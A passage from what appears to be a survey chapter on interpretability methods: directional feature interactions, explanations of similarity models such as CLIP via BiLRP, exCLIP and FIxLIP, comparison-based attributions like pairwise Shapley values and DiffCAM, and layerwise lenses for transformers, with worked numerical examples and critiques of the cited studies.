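The direction may then reflect the attribution method more than the model. Integrated gradients assign x₂ 12 of the 18 joint units only because x₂ is squared in the product. If the data table had a column for z = x₂² instead of x₂, the function would be x₁ + x₁·z at the point (2, 9), with the same output for every case. Integrated gradients would give 11 to x₁ and 9 to z, and the two directional effects would both be 9. Bivariate Shapley values wouldn't change, since they depend only on the model's outputs under masking.

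Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, propose a rival score that averages the change in one word's contribution when another word is added. They report that in "you might not buy the ideas", "might" influences "not" more than "not" influences "might". For two single words, though, their formula averages the symmetric difference from the start of this section, with weights that depend only on the number of other words present. Its exact value is the same in both directions, so the reported asymmetry must come from random sampling or from their implementation. The formula can be asymmetric for groups of words of different sizes.

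Relevance propagation can even give the two directions of an interaction opposite signs. Baniecki and colleagues trained a transformer with 760 parameters to add and subtract integers. For an input that subtracts −5, the minus sign raised the relevance of −5 by 5.38, while −5 made the relevance of the minus sign more negative by 1.95. Both tokens help turn the subtraction into an addition, and the Shapley version gives the pair a single effect. The opposite signs reflect how this form of relevance propagation assigns credit, not two separate facts about how the network does arithmetic.

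### Matching words to parts of an image

The most thorough tests of the Metagame involve CLIP and similar image-caption networks. An ordinary attribution map shows which patches of the image raise the score, but not which word each patch matches. Baniecki and colleagues treat the words as players and each patch's attribution as the payoff. They compute a map for every subset of the words, then calculate each word's Shapley value for each patch. This gives a separate map for each word.

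Each test image is a grid of four photographs, for example of a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, and the text names one to four of the objects. The measure is the share of the explanation that connects each word to the correct photograph. Random scores would reach 0.25. The table compares maps based on the networks' attention weights with two older methods, exCLIP and FIxLIP, which score pairs of words and patches. MetaCLIP-2 is a newer and much larger network than CLIP.

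| Network | Explanation | One object | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Attention map | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| CLIP | Attention map with Metagame | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| CLIP | exCLIP | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CLIP | FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| MetaCLIP-2 | Attention map | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MetaCLIP-2 | Attention map with Metagame | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
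| MetaCLIP-2 | exCLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| MetaCLIP-2 | FIxLIP | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The rise from 0.25 to 0.90 is large partly because the attention map cannot average more than 0.25 with four objects. It is the same map for every word, so any share it gives to the fish is right for "fish" and wrong for the other three words. With one object, where an ordinary map can succeed, the Metagame adds 0.07 on CLIP and 0.01 on MetaCLIP-2.

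Methods that already handle pairs are a fairer comparison. On CLIP, the Metagame beats exCLIP by 0.04 to 0.13. On MetaCLIP-2, its lead is 0.02 with one to three objects and disappears with four. The gap is wider on SigLIP-2, a similar network. With four objects on the larger of two SigLIP-2 versions, the best Metagame result is 0.87, compared with 0.80 for FIxLIP and 0.48 for an adaptation of exCLIP. The Metagame is also much faster than either method here, because four words have only 16 subsets.

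It can't make up for an attribution method that fails on a given network. MaskCLIP, which compares each patch directly with the text, produced maps for MetaCLIP-2 that Baniecki and colleagues could not interpret, so they left that combination out.

Baniecki and colleagues measured how words affect the attribution of patches but not how patches affect the attribution of words, so none of this tests the direction of the influence. The test also assumes that the network connects each word to the object it names. A network that recognised a fish by the hands holding it would still pass if the hands were in the same photograph, and the test would not show whether the network had used the fish or the hands.

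### Concepts in generated images

ConceptAttention, a method for image generators, shows which parts of a picture belong to concepts such as "cat" or "sofa". At each patch, it converts the concepts' logits into shares that add up to 1, so a concept's share depends on which others are on the list. Suppose the exponentials of the logits are 4 for "cat" and 2 each for "dog" and "sofa". Then "cat" has a share of 1 alone, 0.67 with either of the others and 0.5 with both. The Metagame gives "dog" and "sofa" each an effect of −0.25 on the share of "cat".

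For their benchmark, Baniecki and colleagues instead averaged a concept's share over all subsets of the other concepts, weighted as in the Shapley value, which gives 0.72 for "cat". Averaging makes the map depend less on the list, but the result isn't a directional score. They used the maps to find objects in photographs from two standard collections, with the generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. The table shows the percentage of pixels that each version classified correctly.

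| Photographs | Concepts | ConceptAttention | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | one | 83.2 | 90.3 |
| Pascal VOC | several | 61.2 | 80.3 |
| MS COCO | one | 85.2 | 88.9 |
| MS COCO | several | 57.2 | 70.6 |

Two other accuracy measures also improved in all four settings, mostly by less. Some of the gain may come from another change in the new version, which averages the logits over layers before converting them into shares instead of afterwards.

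The calculation needs only one run of the generator, because removing a concept removes one term from the shares. However, the generator has already processed all the concepts together, so a "removed" concept may still have influenced the logits of the others.

### Pairs of words in language models

For language models, the evidence is 21 prompts, which Baniecki and colleagues describe as a showcase. They applied relevance propagation to Google's Gemma 3 models and averaged the scores over up to 100 generated tokens. One prompt was a question about whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest. Ordinary relevance ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, while the Metagame also linked "honey" with "butter". In a radiology report, "embolism" raised the relevance of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the relevance of "embolism". A symmetric score could not have shown this difference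 in direction, though nobody knows whether the model processes the words that way.

They also marked two to four word pairs per prompt that a person would expect to interact, such as "not" and "bad", and checked how highly each method ranked them. For ordinary relevance, they added the two words' scores, so scores with opposite signs cancelled out and the pair ranked low. For the Metagame, they used the larger of the pair's two directional scores, which again leaves the direction untested. They acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would need to measure faithfulness, for instance by removing pairs of tokens.

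### Masking, cost and the number of scores

The results of all these methods depend on the value that replaces a masked feature. In the worked example, if the baseline is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the directional effects (9 and 9, or 6 and 12) become zero, and the whole score of x₂ is attributed to x₂ alone.

When we replace a word in a text to measure its importance, the replacement can itself affect the prediction. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025), a classifier labels "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One can estimate the importance of "plot" by letting a language model fill in the masked words. The probability of "negative" was 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief". By this comparison, "plot" counts heavily against the negative label, although Lu's reference ranking makes it the second most important word in favour. The mismatch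 arises because "practice" itself pushes this classifier further towards "negative". Lu suggests giving less weight to replacements that point to a particular label by themselves, which improved the explanations in removal tests.

The choice of what replaces a masked word can matter more than the differences between methods. Lu and colleagues ranked the words in short film reviews by their scores and deleted the top 20 per cent. For the language network RoBERTa, the probability of the predicted label fell by an average of 0.17 when they had computed the scores with blank padding, and by 0.43 when they had used words drawn at random from the training data. Baniecki and colleagues found much less variation on CLIP and MetaCLIP-2, where three ways of masking words changed the results by at most 0.05. But the individual scores could still differ even when they agree on which quarter of an image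 matches a word.

Bivariate Shapley values take fairly little computation because the masked inputs used to estimate ordinary Shapley values also provide every pairwise score, though the same accuracy requires about twice as many inputs. For film reviews of up to 400 words, Masoomi and colleagues needed 207 seconds per review with plain sampling and 1.9 seconds with a slightly less accurate approximation.

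The Metagame requires a full attribution for every masked input, not just the model's output. Baniecki and colleagues compute it exactly for fewer than 20 features, which can still require half a million attributions. For longer prompts, they sample 32 masked versions for each token other than the one being explained, or 1,248 for a 40-token prompt. Their recommended approximation has to be fitted separately for each token whose score is being explained.

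That prompt would also have 1,600 scores: 40 own parts and 1,560 directional effects. Masoomi and colleagues condense such scores into one ranking with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. The ranking favours words that keep their influence when others are present, but it does not show which word makes which other redundant. Baniecki and colleagues concede that pairwise effects are harder to understand than single scores. They suggest starting with the ordinary attribution and breaking down only the scores that need explaining. For one token of the prompt, that leaves 40 numbers to read.

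## What two inputs share and where they differ

Search engines, face recognition systems and many other applications compare inputs instead of classifying them. Most use an encoder, φ, a network that turns each input into a vector. The similarity of two inputs is then the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

y(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) = Σ φₘ(x) · φₘ(x′),

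where the sum runs over the dimensions m. If both vectors have length 1, this is the cosine similarity.

Suppose φ(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂), and the inputs are x = (1, 2) and x′ = (2, 1). Their vectors are (3, 2) and (3, 1), so their dot-product similarity is 9 + 2 = 11. An ordinary attribution could divide this 11 between the features of one input, giving 3 and 8 for x or 6 and 5 for x′. It would not show which feature of x the model matched with which feature of x′. Similarly, if two photographs each show a dog and a ball, a heat map that highlights all four objects would not show whether the network matched the dogs with each other or one photograph's dog with the other's ball.

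The similarity formula is another reason to score pairs of features. If one vector is all zeros, the similarity is zero whatever the other input contains. So with a baseline of zero, no feature of x has any effect while x′ is masked, and the whole similarity comes from interaction between the two inputs.

### Relevance propagation for pairs of features

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, which extends relevance propagation to pairs of features, one from each input. For a linear encoder, multiplying out the dot product is enough. In the example, the dot product is (x₁ + x₂)(x′₁ + x′₂) + x₂x′₂, and each term of its expansion belongs to one feature of x and one of x′.

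A deep network can't be multiplied out like this, so BiLRP passes relevance from each pair of units to the pairs in the layer below, in proportion to what they sent up:

Rᵢᵢ′ = Σⱼⱼ′ ( zᵢⱼ · zᵢ′ⱼ′ / Σₖₖ′ zₖⱼ · zₖ′ⱼ′ ) · Rⱼⱼ′.

A layer of 10,000 units has 100 million such pairs. Fortunately, the fraction is the product of two ordinary shares, one for each input, so the calculation can keep the inputs apart until the end. One runs ordinary relevance propagation on each input, once for every dimension of its vector. If rᵢₘ(x) is the relevance of feature i for dimension m, the score of a pair is

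Rᵢᵢ′ = Σ rᵢₘ(x) · rᵢ′ₘ(x′),

where the sum again runs over the dimensions. In the example, the first dimension is 3 for both inputs, and it divides into 1 and 2 for x and into 2 and 1 for x′. Multiplying these gives 2, 1, 4 and 2. The second dimension comes only from x₂ and x′₂, so it adds 2 · 1 = 2 to the last pair.

| | x′₁ = 2 | x′₂ = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ = 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
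| Total | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The pair scores add up to the similarity if the network consists of ReLU layers without biases (constants added to a unit's input). The number of backward passes depends on the length of the vectors, and 768 dimensions require 1,536 passes. To reduce this number, Eberle and colleagues first projected their image network's output onto 100 random directions, so they explained an approximation of the original similarity.

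BiLRP was tested on a network trained to reproduce almost perfectly the results of a program that counts the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP's scores came closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods. The best of the three, which multiplies the second derivative for each pair of features by the two features' values, also found most of the matches but added spurious negative scores. BiLRP reduced these by giving slightly more weight to positive contributions. The test relies on the principle that two models with the same outputs should have the same explanation, which relevance propagation itself can violate.

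Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, ran a similar test on text. They trained the language network BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share, then compared the pair scores with the nouns actually shared. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, BiLRP reached 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the method based on second derivatives and 0.67 for comparing the vectors of individual words.

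They also applied BiLRP to general-purpose models. One version of BERT produced similarity scores that had a correlation of only 0.20 with human ratings. Much of the similarity came from matching nouns with other nouns or with verbs, but some came from matching nouns with the marker that separates sentences, which has no meaning of its own.

### Matching words with parts of an image

CLIP scores image-caption pairs with two encoders, one for images and one for captions. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, explain such scores with integrated Jacobians, a method they had developed for text. This version became known as exCLIP. It starts from

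f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, r′) + f(r, r′),

where a is the image, b the caption, r a black image and r′ a caption of blank padding. This is the earlier formula for the interaction of two features, with whole inputs in place of the features. Since the two encoders work independently, the calculation splits into one part for each. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each dimension of a vector changes with each feature of the input. The method averages this table along a straight path from the baseline to the input, as integrated gradients do, and scores each pair by

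Aᵢⱼ = (aᵢ − rᵢ) · (Σ Jₘᵢ · J′ₘⱼ) · (bⱼ − r′ⱼ),

where J and J′ are the averaged tables for the image and the caption, and the sum runs over the dimensions m. The product (aᵢ − rᵢ) · Jₘᵢ is the integrated gradients score of feature i for dimension m. The method therefore multiplies and sums exactly as BiLRP does, but with integrated gradients in place of relevance propagation. In the linear example, with a baseline of zero, it gives the same four scores.

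The scores add up to the four-part expression above, which approximately equals the similarity only if the last three parts are close to zero. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), an exact version exists for text but requires fine-tuning the model first.

Moeller and colleagues selected a word that named an object and checked whether the highest-scoring image patch lay inside the box people had drawn around that object. For OpenAI's CLIP on photographs from the COCO collection, it did in 79.0 per cent of cases. The best alternative, a simpler gradient method, reached 54.6 per cent, and directly multiplying word and patch vectors reached at most 38.1 per cent.

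They then used the same measure to study the networks. For a version of CLIP trained on a different dataset, it rose from 63.3 to 83.2 per cent after fine-tuning on COCO, which they interpret as the network getting better at connecting words with objects. A low result alone could also mean that the explanation is wrong. The method's success on other networks and in removal tests makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The scores are also harder to interpret because they were computed at the second-last layer, where the vector at each position already contains information from other parts of the image.

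The scores also suggest that CLIP penalises mismatches. In photographs containing two different objects, the score between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases, while the score between the word and the other object was negative in 65.6 per cent. About half of the worst failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where certain objects usually appear together.

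FIxLIP finds pair scores by masking instead. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, mask random patches and words, record the similarity each time, and fit

similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

to the results, where the sums run over the patches and words that remain and over all pairs of them. Unlike exCLIP, this includes the effects of single features and of pairs within the caption or within the image. Each feature stays in the input with probability p. The pair scores are then weighted Banzhaf interactions, which resemble Shapley interactions but weight the masked inputs differently. A higher p keeps the masked inputs closer to real ones. In tests that removed less than half the input, the scores fitted with p = 0.7 worked better, and in tests that removed more than half, those fitted with p = 0.3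 did.

The separate encoders greatly reduce the computation this takes. After encoding 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, FIxLIP can combine them into a million pairs and compute each pair's similarity with a single dot product. This made the model's part of the calculation more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster. A larger version of CLIP divides an image into 196 patches, which together with 30 pieces of text make 25,425 pairs of features. For such inputs, FIxLIP first selects the features with the largest individual scores and fits only the pairs among them.

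On grids of four photographs like those in the previous section, exCLIP matched words with the right photographs better than FIxLIP when the caption named four objects (0.92 compared with 0.85), but worse when it named one (0.73 compared with 0.83). The Metagame later did better than both on CLIP. FIxLIP was better than exCLIP at finding which features change the similarity most when removed or kept. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this to the effects that exCLIP leaves out, though FIxLIP also has an advantage in a test that masks inputs because it is fitted to masked inputs. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) later applied FIxLIP to a biomedical relative of CLIP.

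### Recognising individual animals

Ecologists use similarity networks to decide whether two photographs show the same giraffe or turtle, for example to estimate the size of a population. Older software compared small details such as spots and could draw lines between the matching ones, which made its suggested matches easy to check. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) presents PAIR-X, which produces similar pictures for deep networks.

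1. At a middle layer, compare the vectors for every location in the two photographs. Keep a match only if each location is the other's closest counterpart.
2. Use relevance propagation to find how much each location contributed to the similarity, and multiply the relevance of the two locations in each match. Keep the matches with the highest products.
3. Propagate the relevance of these matches back to the pixels, and give each match its own colour.

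Unlike a BiLRP score, this product uses each location's total relevance, which includes its contributions through all parts of the other photograph. In the linear example, the totals are 3 and 8 for x and 6 and 5 for x′. The product would be 48 for x₂ and x′₁ and 40 for x₂ and x′₂, although BiLRP gives both pairs a score of 4. PAIR-X pairs locations only in its first step, so a line between two locations shows that they have similar middle-layer features and that each contributed to the similarity score, but not that this particular match raised the score.

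Shrack and colleagues tested PAIR-X on 35 public datasets, 34 of animals and one of buildings. They measured whether the matches fit a single change of viewpoint, as they should if both photographs show the same animal. In 29 datasets, this measure helped separate correct from incorrect pairs that the network had scored as about equally similar. It worked well for giraffes but not for dogs, because PAIR-X readily matched the eyes and noses of different dogs. Pictures of these matches can mislead viewers into thinking that two dogs are the same.

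The result suggests that the pictures can help people check a match, but it doesn't show whether they explain the network faithfully. Two pairs can have the same similarity for different reasons, and a faithful explanation should reveal those reasons. But the arrangement of the matches may also contain information that doesn't affect the network's final score.

The evidence from users consists of interviews with three giraffe experts. All found PAIR-X more helpful than Grad-CAM++, a heat map method that tended to highlight the giraffe's whole side. They disagreed about whether PAIR-X was better than the older software's pictures. One preferred the older pictures after years of using them, while another thought they showed too many matches to be readable. A typical explanation takes four seconds, which matters to people who check thousands of photographs, and one of the three experts had reviewed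 more than 100,000.

### Similar for the wrong reasons

Two inputs can have high similarity because of a detail unrelated to the intended comparison. Eberle and colleagues compared neighbouring frames of sports videos to measure how well an image network recognises a scene when things in it move. The similarity was high, but in a clip of a corner kick, much of it came from the corner flag, which stood still. In a clip of a golfer, some came from a small red object in the grass.

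*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows how such matches can lead to errors in classifying chest X-rays. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.) The paper examines PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated two scans of COVID-19 patients as similar mainly because both contained written annotations. A classifier that used PubMedCLIP's vectors to detect COVID-19 had an accuracy of 88.6 per cent, averaged over the two classes. It correctly rejected every COVID-negative scan from one source, but wrongly flagged 40 per cent of those from the other source, which had also supplied all the positive scans. That percentage is imprecise because the test included only 25 negative scans from that source.

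Kauffmann and colleagues ran the same experiment on ordinary photographs, which allows a better check because they compared several networks and changed the suspected detail. BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained only on images, matched the trucks themselves. For photographs of fish, all three matched the people in the pictures and largely ignored the fish. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on each network's vectors, first on the original photographs and then on photographs where the detail no longer helps, because every photograph in the truck test has the logo and every photograph in the fish test includes people.

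| Network | Trucks: original | With logo | Fish: original | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The results for trucks fit the explanations closely, since only CLIP lost much accuracy. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text also brought CLIP's accuracy on photographs with the logo back to 85.0 per cent. The results for fish are less clear, because CLIP lost only slightly more accuracy than the network trained with labels. Photographs with people may therefore simply be harder to classify.

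CLIP learns from captions, and text in a picture often helps identify its caption. This explains an example from Baniecki and colleagues, in which FIxLIP's strongest interaction was between "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the word "dollar".

Opitz and colleagues point out that a single text similarity score can reflect shared meaning, a shared topic or merely shared words. They cite a study in which most search models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. A model can therefore give two contradictory sentences a high similarity score.

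### A second input as the baseline

One can also ask why a model gave two inputs different outputs, such as why it valued one house more highly than another. When the second input is the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the difference between the two outputs among the input features.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in 2017, runs a network on an input and on a reference, and compares the value of every unit in the two runs. It then works backward through the network to attribute the difference in output to the differences in the input features. The reference was usually a neutral input, but the calculation works just as well with another real input.

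Subtracting two ordinary attributions can give a different answer. For example, the earlier function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁·x₂² outputs 20 for the input (2, 3) and 15 for the input (3, 2). The table shows the Shapley values.

| Explanation | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3), baseline of zero | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| (3, 2), baseline of zero | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| First row minus second | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 3), with (3, 2) as the baseline | −7.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

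Starting from (3, 2), changing x₁ to 2 lowers the output from 15 to 10. If x₂ has already changed, the same change to x₁ lowers the output from 30 to 20. The average of the two effects is −7.5. Subtracting the two inputs' ordinary attributions instead gives x₁ a score of +2, which suggests that lowering x₁ raised the output. Each ordinary attribution describes a change from zero, so their difference doesn't describe the change from one input to the other.

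Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, call such scores pairwise Shapley values. For a set S of features, the output to use in the Shapley formula is

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest),

where the features in S come from the input x and the rest from the comparison x′. Swapping the two inputs reverses the sign of every score. A feature with the same value in both scores zero, and if only one feature differs, it receives the whole gap.

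The idea comes from estate agents, who value a house by comparing it with similar houses sold recently. In one explanation of a price model for King County, Washington, a house was 430 square feet smaller than the one it was compared with, which lowered its predicted price by $27,000. Its traffic noise was two levels lower, which raised the price by $38,000. In ordinary explanations for the same house, its 1,360 square feet lowered the price by $97,000 under one kind of masking and by $316,000 under another, and the reader could not tell in either case what size of house it was being compared with.

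Xu and colleagues chose comparison houses at random, by general similarity, or by criteria that estate agents would use. The average effect of a square foot was between $189 and $191 with all three methods. They report no significant differences between the three distributions, but their table gives p-values of 0.0004 or less for random choices compared with the other two. Feature scores had the expected direction more often when the houses were more similar, such as a higher price for a larger house. This is desirable if the model has learned sensible relationships, but if it hasn't, a faithful explanation should sometimes include scores that look wrong.

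Comparing similar houses also helps because the calculation runs the model on mixtures of the two inputs, and mixing a cottage with a mansion can produce a house that could not exist. For an unusual house, however, the data may not contain a good comparison. The method takes 0.08 seconds per explanation, the same as ordinary Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Both are fast because they use only one baseline.

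### Swapping patches between photographs

Mixing the features of two houses is straightforward because both have the same columns, but the same position in two photographs of birds may show a beak in one and a branch in the other. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed a method that searches for the regions to exchange. It takes two photographs, one that the network assigns to one class and one from another class, and divides the network's internal representation of each into a grid of cells. It then tries replacing each cell of the first with each cell of the second, keeps the replacement that gives the second class the highest probability, and repeats this until the predicted class changes. With a grid of 7 by 7 cells, the first step has 2,401 possible replacements.

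The result might be that the network would have assigned the first bird to the other species if it had the second bird's head. This counterfactual is valid because the search stops only when the class changes, but choosing one replacement at a time does not guarantee the smallest set of replacements. The method exchanges internal representations rather than pixels, so no actual photograph corresponds to the result. Each cell may also contain information from its surroundings. Other researchers swap internal activations to find where in a network a difference between two inputs takes effect.

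### Comparing an input with a group

A single comparison photograph may be unusual. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (2025), instead compare an image with a whole group. Many image networks end with a stack of maps, called channels, that each respond to some pattern at every location. Let z be the list of each channel's average over the image, μ the mean of these lists for the group, and S a matrix that describes how much the group's members vary. DiffCAM gives the channels the weights

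w = S⁻¹ · (z − μ)

and adds up the weighted maps to make a heat map. A channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in it while the group's members hardly differ from one another. Suppose z is (5, 3), μ is (3, 2), and the group's variation is 4 in the first channel and 0.5 in the second, with no correlation between them. The differences are 2 and 1, but the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.5 = 2. The second channel counts more, although the image differs less in it.

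The group an input is compared with determines what the comparison explains. Comparing a handwritten 9 with all other digits shows what makes it a 9, and comparing it with only zeros shows why it is not a 0. Li and colleagues also compared misclassified zeros with other zeros, and the heat maps highlighted gaps in the loop and stray strokes that may have caused the errors.

DiffCAM never uses the network's prediction, so it can explain networks that only produce vectors, but a difference it highlights may not have affected the decision. Li and colleagues describe a model that uses reading and writing scores, mainly writing, to predict whether a student will pass a language test. One student who fails writes as well as the average student who passes, but reads worse. DiffCAM identifies reading as the reason, because that is where the student differs from those who pass. But the smallest change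 that would alter the prediction is an improvement in writing.

Li and colleagues tested DiffCAM on 1,000 ordinary photographs by removing the regions each method highlighted and measuring the drop in the prediction. DiffCAM did about as well as other heat map methods. It did better at locating signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, scoring 0.492 to GradCAM's 0.467, though this score measures agreement with doctors rather than with the network. They also compared it with the patch-swapping method on photographs of similar bird species, using the body parts that differ between the species as the correct answer. DiffCAM had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.17, compared with 0.57 and 0.12 for patch swapping. Both methods missed most of the differences that people had listed, although a network may not need all of them to tell the species apart.

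### How the comparison decides the answer

Comparing an input with two different reference inputs can lead to opposite explanations, even if the model gives both reference inputs the same output. In the worked example, f(1, 3) and f(2, 2) are both 10, and f(2, 3) is 10 higher. This difference comes entirely from x₁ when (2, 3) is compared with (1, 3), and entirely from x₂ when it is compared with (2, 2). Both explanations are correct, and neither shows that the other feature is unimportant to the model.

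Whoever chooses the comparison input can influence which features appear to matter. A nearby input isolates a few differences, a typical member of another class shows what is usual in that class, and a random input mixes many differences together. An explanation is therefore incomplete unless it states which input was used for comparison.

This is a particular problem when someone uses such explanations to look for discrimination. Suppose a lender explains each refusal of a woman by comparing her with the most similar approved woman. Sex has the same value in both inputs, so its pairwise Shapley value is zero in every explanation, even if the model would have approved many of these applicants with their sex changed to male.

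## How explanations change from layer to layer

One can also compare the layers of a single network. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a language model should continue with "Austin". Someone who looks inside the model might want to know three different things:

- what the model would output if it stopped after a given layer
- which words of the prompt a layer's representation depends on, separately or jointly
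- at which layer replacing Dallas with Oakland, a city in California, changes the answer

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a word may be easy to read from a layer even though later layers never use it.

### Reading a hidden layer as a prediction

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its own result to it:

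hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ).

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this last step to an earlier layer,

LogitLens(hₗ) = norm(hₗ) · W,

as if all the later layers added zero.

But later layers seldom add zero, even on average. For example, ignoring the rescaling, the hidden state after layer 10 might give "the" a logit of 3 and "Austin" a logit of 2. If the later layers lower the logit of "the" by 2 on every input, the logit lens shows "the" at layer 10, but the model outputs "Austin". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the lens favours some tokens over others, compared with the model's final output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits in most layers.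 By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by only 0.0068 bits. For two other models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ).

The constant bₗ approximates what the later layers add on average, which in the example is −2 for "the". The matrix Aₗ accounts for layers that store the same information along different directions. Training adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ, to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output. On the models tested, with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, and found that these tended to affect the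 model's output strongly too.

A lens trained to match the final output can learn what the later layers usually do, and so show an answer that the model has not yet computed. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) relays the observation that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate steps.

Early readings can also look like guesses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80 per cent of these early readings differed from the final prediction. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model starts with statistical guesses and refines them. However, a lens that ignored the hidden state would also show frequent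 tokens, since those are the best guess without any information. Gupta and colleagues report checks that the readings reflect the information in the early layers, but this lens would give the same readings for a layer that holds little information as for one that promotes frequent tokens.

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoids training on the final output. For each layer, it averages over 1,000 prompts how a small change in one token's hidden state affects the final hidden states of that token and later ones:

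Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

Applying the model's last step to Jₗhₗ then gives the words that the hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later. The lens covers only single-token words, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers.

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on questions like the one about Dallas, using the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it. For the 25 questions about American states that the model answered correctly, the state first appeared in the Jacobian lens's top five for the city's token at a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. Someone who used only the logit lens could easily have missed the intermediate step.

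Zahedi and colleagues also gave the model questions to answer step by step, and checked whether either lens ranked the right answer first anywhere in the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The Jacobian lens did so for 92 per cent of the correctly answered questions about single facts and 43 per cent of those that combined two facts. It ranked a plausible wrong answer first in at most 5 per cent. For puzzles about putting objects in order, it ranked the right answer first in only 5 per cent, less often than the wrong one. The researchers did not edit the hidden states in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the model used the answers that were readable early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about the logit lens in general, calling it correlational rather than causal.

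### Interactions that persist, appear or disappear

A lens gives a prediction but doesn't show which input features it depends on. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, address this by computing interactions, the joint effects of sets of features, at each layer. An interaction requires a single output number, and a layer has many. They therefore freeze the network and train a linear classifier on each layer's values to do the network's own task. The output number is

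v(x) = log [ p / (1 − p) ],

where p is the probability that this classifier gives the correct class.

Cheng and colleagues then mask every combination of a small number of selected patches or words. Like Zhang and colleagues, they allow both interactions that need all their features and interactions that need any one of them. The outputs alone don't determine how to divide the effects between the two kinds, so they choose the division that gives the interactions the smallest total strength, allowing small corrections for noise. They keep only interactions whose strength is more than 5 per cent of the strongest one's.

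The comparison between a layer and the final output measures the interaction strength they share. If an interaction has the same sign in both, the smaller strength persists, and any excess is forgotten if it is in the layer or new if it is in the output. If the signs differ, nothing persists. The table applies this to invented numbers for a photograph of a dog.

| Features | Layer 3 | Final output | Persists | Forgotten | New |
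|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye and nose | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| nose and grass | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| eye and mouth | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total strength | 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Layer 3 already has 60 per cent of the final strength, but 70 per cent of its own strength later disappears.

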